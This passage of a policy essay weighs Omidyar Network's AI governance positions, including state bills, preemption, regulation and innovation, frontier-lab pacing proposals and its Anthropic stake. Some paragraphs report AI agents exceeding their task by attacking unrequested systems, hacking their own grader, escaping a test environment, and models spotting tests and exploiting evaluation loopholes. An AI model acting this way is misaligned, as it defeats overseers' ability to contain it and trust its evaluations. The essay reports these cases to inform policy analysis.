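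Omidyar Network did support mandatory audits elsewhere. In its July 2026 letter on companion chatbots, it backed AB 2023 and SB 1119, which the Assembly committee said that month would require operators to have an annual independent audit. The Assembly passed SB 1119 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

### The other letters of 2026

Three more letters concern laws that would apply to AI companies along with other businesses. California's antitrust law, unlike most states', does not cover a single firm that abuses its dominance without conspiring with others. Deb (2026) supported AB 1776, which would change that. The California Law Revision Commission (2026), whose study led to the bill, reported that the Assembly passed it on 27 May. Deb's letter describes monopolies that "erect barriers to responsible innovation". This improves on Omidyar Network's usual wording, "cease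 to innovate" on its website, because it could also describe an AI company that is still innovating.

AB 2246 would repair California's 2022 children's design code, which covers AI products that minors are likely to use. Federal judges had struck down parts of the code as unconstitutional, and Deb (2026) argued that the revision answered their objections about vagueness and free speech while keeping the core protections. Counting signed bills as successes can therefore be misleading, because courts can block the resulting laws. The third bill, SB 923, would let people make a company delete personal data that it had bought from others. Deb (2026) noted that the current right to deletion does not cover data from third-party brokers.

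In August, Omidyar Network also backed SB 1159, which would reserve rights under open-meeting and public-records laws for humans. Deb warns in a letter that machine-written comments could swamp public consultations and exaggerate support for a policy. The bill is meant to protect government from AI so that officials can still hear the people they answer to.

### The case against preemption

This work in the states would lose much of its value if Congress preempted, or overrode, state laws. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Kubzansky urged Congress to reject it, though he acknowledged that Omidyar Network, as an investor in AI companies and funds, was "especially aware" of the risks that "a patch-work of muddled regulations" created. He thought better rules were the solution, and that ignoring the problems for a decade would be worse.

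The Senate voted the moratorium down on 1 July by 99 to 1. In an Omidyar Network statement, Kubzansky welcomed the result and asked for national standards that would "complement and build on the states' momentum". After President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December, Kubzansky repeated Omidyar Network's concession about inconsistent rules and again asked for a federal framework that copied the best features of state laws.

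The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also called for a federal law to override many of them, with an exception for child safety, one of the concerns Kubzansky accused the administration of ignoring. Omidyar Network's headline described the order as "banning state AI regulations", which overstated its effect, since a president cannot repeal state laws by order.

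The concession about inconsistent rules is the weakest point in Omidyar Network's argument. National standards that "build on" state laws sound like a floor, which states may exceed. A floor would protect people in states with no AI laws, but a company would still face different requirements in California and New York. Only a ceiling would remove those differences, and it would do so by preempting state laws. Omidyar Network seems to think the differences are worth accepting, and its argument would be stronger if it said so.

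There is some evidence that the cost is manageable. New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, and the Assembly committee describes the Illinois bill as "largely mirroring" SB 53 apart from its audits. States copy one another, so their laws need not all be different. Audit rules have diverged more, as TechNet pointed out.

A good federal law would be better than either a patchwork or a moratorium. When Newsom signed the two audit bills, he called for "robust, national regulations" (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Earlier, in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. That audit requirement is stricter than any California has enacted. Omidyar Network's opposition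 to preemption makes most sense as a position for the period before Congress acts. In July 2025 it called for comprehensive federal legislation and said that "until then" states must be free to experiment (Omidyar Network, 2025).

In that July statement, Omidyar Network responded to the White House's AI Action Plan. It welcomed the plan's research hub on AI and work, its investment in public research infrastructure and computing access, and its support for open-source models. It opposed the demand for "ideological neutrality" in AI, doubted that data centres would create many lasting jobs, and criticised the lack of any liability framework. Its main complaint was that the plan rested on "a dangerous fallacy: that regulation stifles innovation".

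### Does regulation spur innovation?

Omidyar Network has claimed with varying strength that governance helps innovation. In 2023 it argued that good governance can encourage advances. In May 2025 Kubzansky said that governance could do so "when done well". By July he had dropped that condition, saying that AI regulation "doesn't stifle innovation—it spurs it". In its response to the Action Plan, Omidyar Network went further, saying that strong guardrails "make true innovation and investment possible". This last claim is hard to believe, since investors have put record sums into AI companies while few binding rules applied to them.

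The response to the Action Plan cites cars and medicines as evidence that rules sped up adoption by building trust and putting competitors on equal terms. Adoption is not the same as innovation, and cars were widely adopted before the rules arrived. Most American households already owned one in 1966, when Congress passed the first general vehicle safety law. Safety rules have since helped cut deaths per mile driven by about three-quarters, which is a good argument for regulation but doesn't show that it speeds up adoption. Exhaust rules would have been a better example. In 1970 Congress required pollution cuts that existing engines could not achieve, and carmakers responded by fitting catalytic converters. SB 53 sets no comparable target that would require developers to invent new technology.

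Medicines are a harder case for Omidyar Network. After 1962, when Congress began to require proof that a drug worked, the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law in a 1973 study. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that other countries saw one too, so it is uncertain how much the law contributed. Proof of effectiveness surely helps doctors trust new drugs, but patients may have had fewer of them.

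More recent studies also find drawbacks to regulation. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French companies with close to 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. When demand rose, companies just below that size innovated less in response than others did, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The researchers estimated that this reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Neither study weighs those losses against everything the rules protected, such as workers' rights or privacy.

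However, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries with rising pollution-control costs later spent more on research but did not obtain more patents.

These findings support the cautious wording of May 2025 but contradict the July slogan. A rule's effect on innovation depends on what it requires and of whom. SB 53 spares small companies its heaviest duties and, in the words of Wiener's release, "codifies" voluntary commitments that the leading labs had already made, so it probably does little to slow innovation or speed it up. A stricter law might delay or block some products and still be worth having if it prevented serious harm. Omidyar Network could make that argument for accountability without promising that regulation won't slow innovation.

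## How these positions compare with AI-safety and frontier-lab accounts of the risks

Omidyar Network, AI-safety advocates and some leading AI companies have supported the same laws, including SB 53, but they disagree about which risks worry them most.

AI-safety advocates put catastrophic risk first, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass harm, for example by helping someone build a bioweapon or by escaping human control. The worst cases, called existential, threaten human survival or would permanently end human control of the future. Societies can recover from most other harms and compensate the victims, so advocates think even a modest chance of an existential outcome deserves a great deal of effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones.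 He does not expect good engineering and moderate caution to be enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a wider scope, covering fraud and effects on jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait may act too late.

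The frontier labs, which train the most capable general models, share many of the advocates' fears but believe that careful companies can manage the risks. Their proposals now include limits on how fast they develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing down (Amodei 2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

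Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies' liability for harm intact, which is much the same as what Omidyar Network wants.

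In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They argue that cautious labs will otherwise fall behind. In September the company halted work on its strongest models because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment, and it says it lost ground to competitors by doing so. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

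Omidyar Network begins by asking who decides and who benefits. This concern is separate from safety, because it would still apply to a perfectly safe AI system owned by five people, and giving everybody a share in a dangerous system would not make it safe.

### Deb's argument about known harms

In his November 2023 essay on the OpenAI crisis, Deb divided supporters of AI regulation into two camps. One wanted regulation to focus solely on long-term harms, because AI might threaten humanity's existence. The other, mostly researchers and civil society groups, was working on immediate harms such as algorithmic bias and financial scams. Deb sided with the second camp, writing that society can't guard against long-term risks "without first confronting the known harms". He gave no reason for this claim, and putting known harms first fits poorly with his closing request that readers reject "an either/or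 mindset".

Taken literally, this claim about which work must come first is wrong. Scientists can test whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus while others work to fix biased lending software. The United States banned discrimination in lending more than fifty years ago and has not eliminated it, so work on catastrophic risk would never start if it had to wait for that.

Amodei's September essay partly supports Deb's timing. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, focusing on known harms was more reasonable when Deb wrote than it is now. Safety advocates can answer that laws and testing bodies take years to build, so preparation had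 to begin before the danger was visible.

Deb may have meant that present harms deserve a larger share of the available money and attention. Whether that is right depends on what other funders support. Other philanthropies, notably Coefficient Giving, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds, have long supported work on catastrophic risk, so a smaller organisation with good contacts among unions and civil rights groups may achieve more by supporting those groups.

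Political attention is harder to divide, because legislators bargain over packages of measures. Mowshowitz would let a federal law override state laws on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, which he regards as ordinary regulatory questions, but not on frontier models. Omidyar Network spent part of 2026 urging California to protect children from companion chatbots. A deal on Mowshowitz's terms could give up such laws in exchange for keeping SB 53.

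Deb's argument is strongest as a claim that the institutions and rules a country builds to deal with known harms also help it deal with catastrophic ones. The campaign for SB 53 supports this. Encode (2025), an AI policy group, joined 22 other organisations in asking Governor Newsom to sign the bill. Many of them, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction, work on children's safety, although SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes. The signatories argued that protections like the bill's in the early days of social media would have let whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, come forward years earlier. Omidyar Network did not sign the letter, but it endorsed the bill separately, and two groups it funds, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, signed the letter.

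Safety advocates reply that some dangers also need their own tools. An auditor can check a hiring system for bias by comparing its decisions about similar applicants of different races. To test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, evaluators may give one group of novices access to the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well each group plans the steps of making a pathogen. This test requires biologists, secure facilities and a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

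The two kinds of test also require different degrees of openness. Deb suggested that AI companies and their major investors publish safety commitments for civil society to audit. This would suit tests for bias, where publicity helps victims and embarrasses offenders, but publishing the full results of a bioweapons test could help an attacker. Liability is also better suited to bias, because a court can make a lender compensate the people it turned away, but no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

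Whistleblower protections, incident reports and independent auditors therefore serve both purposes. Work on bias does not produce tests for dangerous capabilities, so those tests need separate funding.

### Axios's summary

In December 2023 Axios' *Scoop* reported that Omidyar Network's $30 million was meant "to prioritize immediate AI risks over existential AI risks". The wording is Axios' own, but it had some basis in focus groups that Omidyar Network had commissioned to help it choose projects. Participants said that racial bias, deepfakes and the protection of intellectual property should take priority over existential risk, though their views don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

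The first grants mostly fit the summary. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute received money to bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures, and two policy groups were to develop proposals that included public AI. A grant to Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems by trying to make them fail, is harder to classify because evaluators also use this method to look for catastrophic risks.

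The summary is too simple to describe Omidyar Network's whole position. In its 2023 paper, the organisation listed bioweapons among the harms to prevent, and it later endorsed both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It opened its RAISE Act endorsement by saying that safety plans should stop AI from enabling "widespread harm, automated crime, or the development of bioweapons".

These risks are catastrophic but not necessarily existential, since a biological attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival. Omidyar Network's formal positions contain almost nothing about extinction or permanent loss of control, so Axios was nearly right about existential risk in the strict sense. The organisation has taken catastrophic risk more seriously in its endorsements than in its announced grants.

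### The forecast about audits

In the 2023 paper, Omidyar Network warned that "by most accounts" society had two to three years before AI models would be too sophisticated, and the technology too embedded, "to track, manage, audit, or inspect". It did not identify any of these accounts. The three-year period ended in September 2026.

Omidyar Network's forecast that more sophisticated models would reveal less was wrong if taken literally, because in some respects these models have given researchers more to study. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who can examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

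Even so, audits have become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack into the system grading them. OpenAI wants its first capability limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which suggests it thinks people might lose that ability.

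Omidyar Network was therefore right about the direction but too pessimistic about the timing. It also paid too little attention to whether evaluators can get access to models. Anthropic's evaluators can inspect its models because the company gave them access, and an uncooperative lab could refuse however simple its models were. A law could require labs to grant access.

### Competition and pacing

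Omidyar Network wants more competition, which conflicts with calls to slow AI down. More competitors could spread power more widely, but each has a reason to release its next model before the others do, and to cut back on testing if that saves time. An agreement to limit the pace of development could reduce this incentive to rush, but it could also keep today's leading companies dominant, with government approval.

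The conflict is partly legal. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which is presumably why Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Omidyar Network funds groups that want stronger competition law.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Michele Jawando, then about to become Omidyar Network's chief executive, had said something similar six months earlier, during Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models. "The responsible and safe use of AI shouldn’t be just one company’s mantra," she told the Associated Press in a story run by Action News Jax. She was arguing that safety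 should depend on public rules, even when a company's own rules are good.

Her remark is a reasonable guide to how Omidyar Network might respond to the labs' proposals, but the organisation does not appear to have commented publicly on them by early December 2026. This is surprising, because Amodei and Altman are asking for limits on an industry that Omidyar Network has long wanted to restrain, and the organisation often asks who gets to decide such matters.

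Pacing could entrench the leading labs or let challengers catch up, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading lab's model scores 100 on an agreed measure of ability and a challenger's scores 80. If every lab may improve by 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind. If nobody may pass 110 until safeguards improve, the challenger can catch up. OpenAI proposes the second kind of limit, while a speed limit like Amodei's could work more like the first. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would probably benefit Anthropic's shareholders more than its rivals.

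Supporters of pacing can answer that it would not be a cartel, because public authorities would set the limits and independent evaluators would check them. The strictest duties would also fall on the leading labs, because they are closest to the limits. Antitrust authorities could go on policing prices, mergers and cloud contracts. This is a good answer if governments do set the limits, but a much weaker one if the labs write the rules and governments merely approve them.

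Supporters of competition can answer that concentrated power is itself a danger, because a company's mistakes are hard to correct when it has no serious rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman proposed the limits, also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Much of the competition Omidyar Network favours takes place below the frontier, so a hospital start-up that adapts an open model, or a university that uses a public computing cluster, does not add another company to the race.

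Public limits on the most capable models and open competition everywhere else would satisfy most of both sides' concerns. The conflict would remain at the frontier, because each additional lab is another company that must accept the limits and admit inspectors. Omidyar Network has never said whether it wants more frontier labs or only more firms independent of them, and the debate over pacing makes that question hard to avoid.

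### The Anthropic shares

Omidyar Network also has a small financial stake in Anthropic, one of the frontier labs. In March 2024, together with the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, it bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Mike Kubzansky had first tried to join one of Anthropic's own funding rounds but was too late. The purchase gave the foundations a relationship with Anthropic but did not fund its work, because the money went to FTX.

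The published share counts can be reconciled, although they look inconsistent. FTX sold nearly 30 million shares for $884 million, or about $30 each. At that price, Omidyar Network's $1.5 million bought about 50,000 shares, and the three foundations' combined $7.5 million bought about 250,000. Omidyar Network (2024) announced a purchase of "just under 50,000 shares" "alongside" the other two, a figure that a reader could easily mistake for the three foundations' total.

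Omidyar Network said it invested in Anthropic partly because of the company's reputation for transparency, accountability and safety. It noted that 1,000 Americans had contributed to Claude's constitution, although the public's rules had only a small influence on the commercial models. It also liked Anthropic's long-term benefit trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and so provides "a buffer against direct investor influence". Yet it hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect that mission, and the trust would limit their influence too.

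Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that the foundations were "under no illusions" about their influence. They had no special agreement with Anthropic and hoped only for regular conversations. He said their main request was for workers to have "a seat at the table" when a business introduced AI, and he suggested that Anthropic might give customers a toolkit of good practices. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs and make others more valuable and better paid.

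The request was sensible but modest, because Anthropic could easily recommend consultation to its customers, and a toolkit would not require any of them to consult anyone. ImpactAlpha, which discloses financial ties to both Ford and Omidyar Network, reported that a couple of other foundations withdrew because they doubted the investment would do any good. Among other things, they asked why such a rich company needed their money.

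All three buyers recognised the danger of "impact washing", in which a charity's name makes a company look more responsible than it is. They told ImpactAlpha that they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its values, but the article gives no test for judging this. Omidyar Network says on its website that it helps Anthropic honour its social commitments, as 凤凰网 reported in November 2026. Examples of what Anthropic did differently as a result would make that claim more convincing.

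The threat to sell is probably less effective now. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it went public that month (Anthropic, 2026). Selling a holding as small as Omidyar Network's would barely affect the market, so only the publicity could hurt the company.

Omidyar Network seems to have kept its shares at least until the listing. 凤凰网, relaying ZeroHedge, described it as a current investor with a stake worth more than $55 million when trading opened. But 50,000 shares at $83 would be worth only about $4 million. The larger sum would require a share split since 2024 or further purchases, and 凤凰网 mentions neither. Omidyar Network does not appear to have said whether it has sold any shares since the listing.

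The investment is also awkward for Omidyar Network's argument about Big Tech. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it. Deb had criticised this kind of dependence four months before Omidyar Network bought its Anthropic shares.
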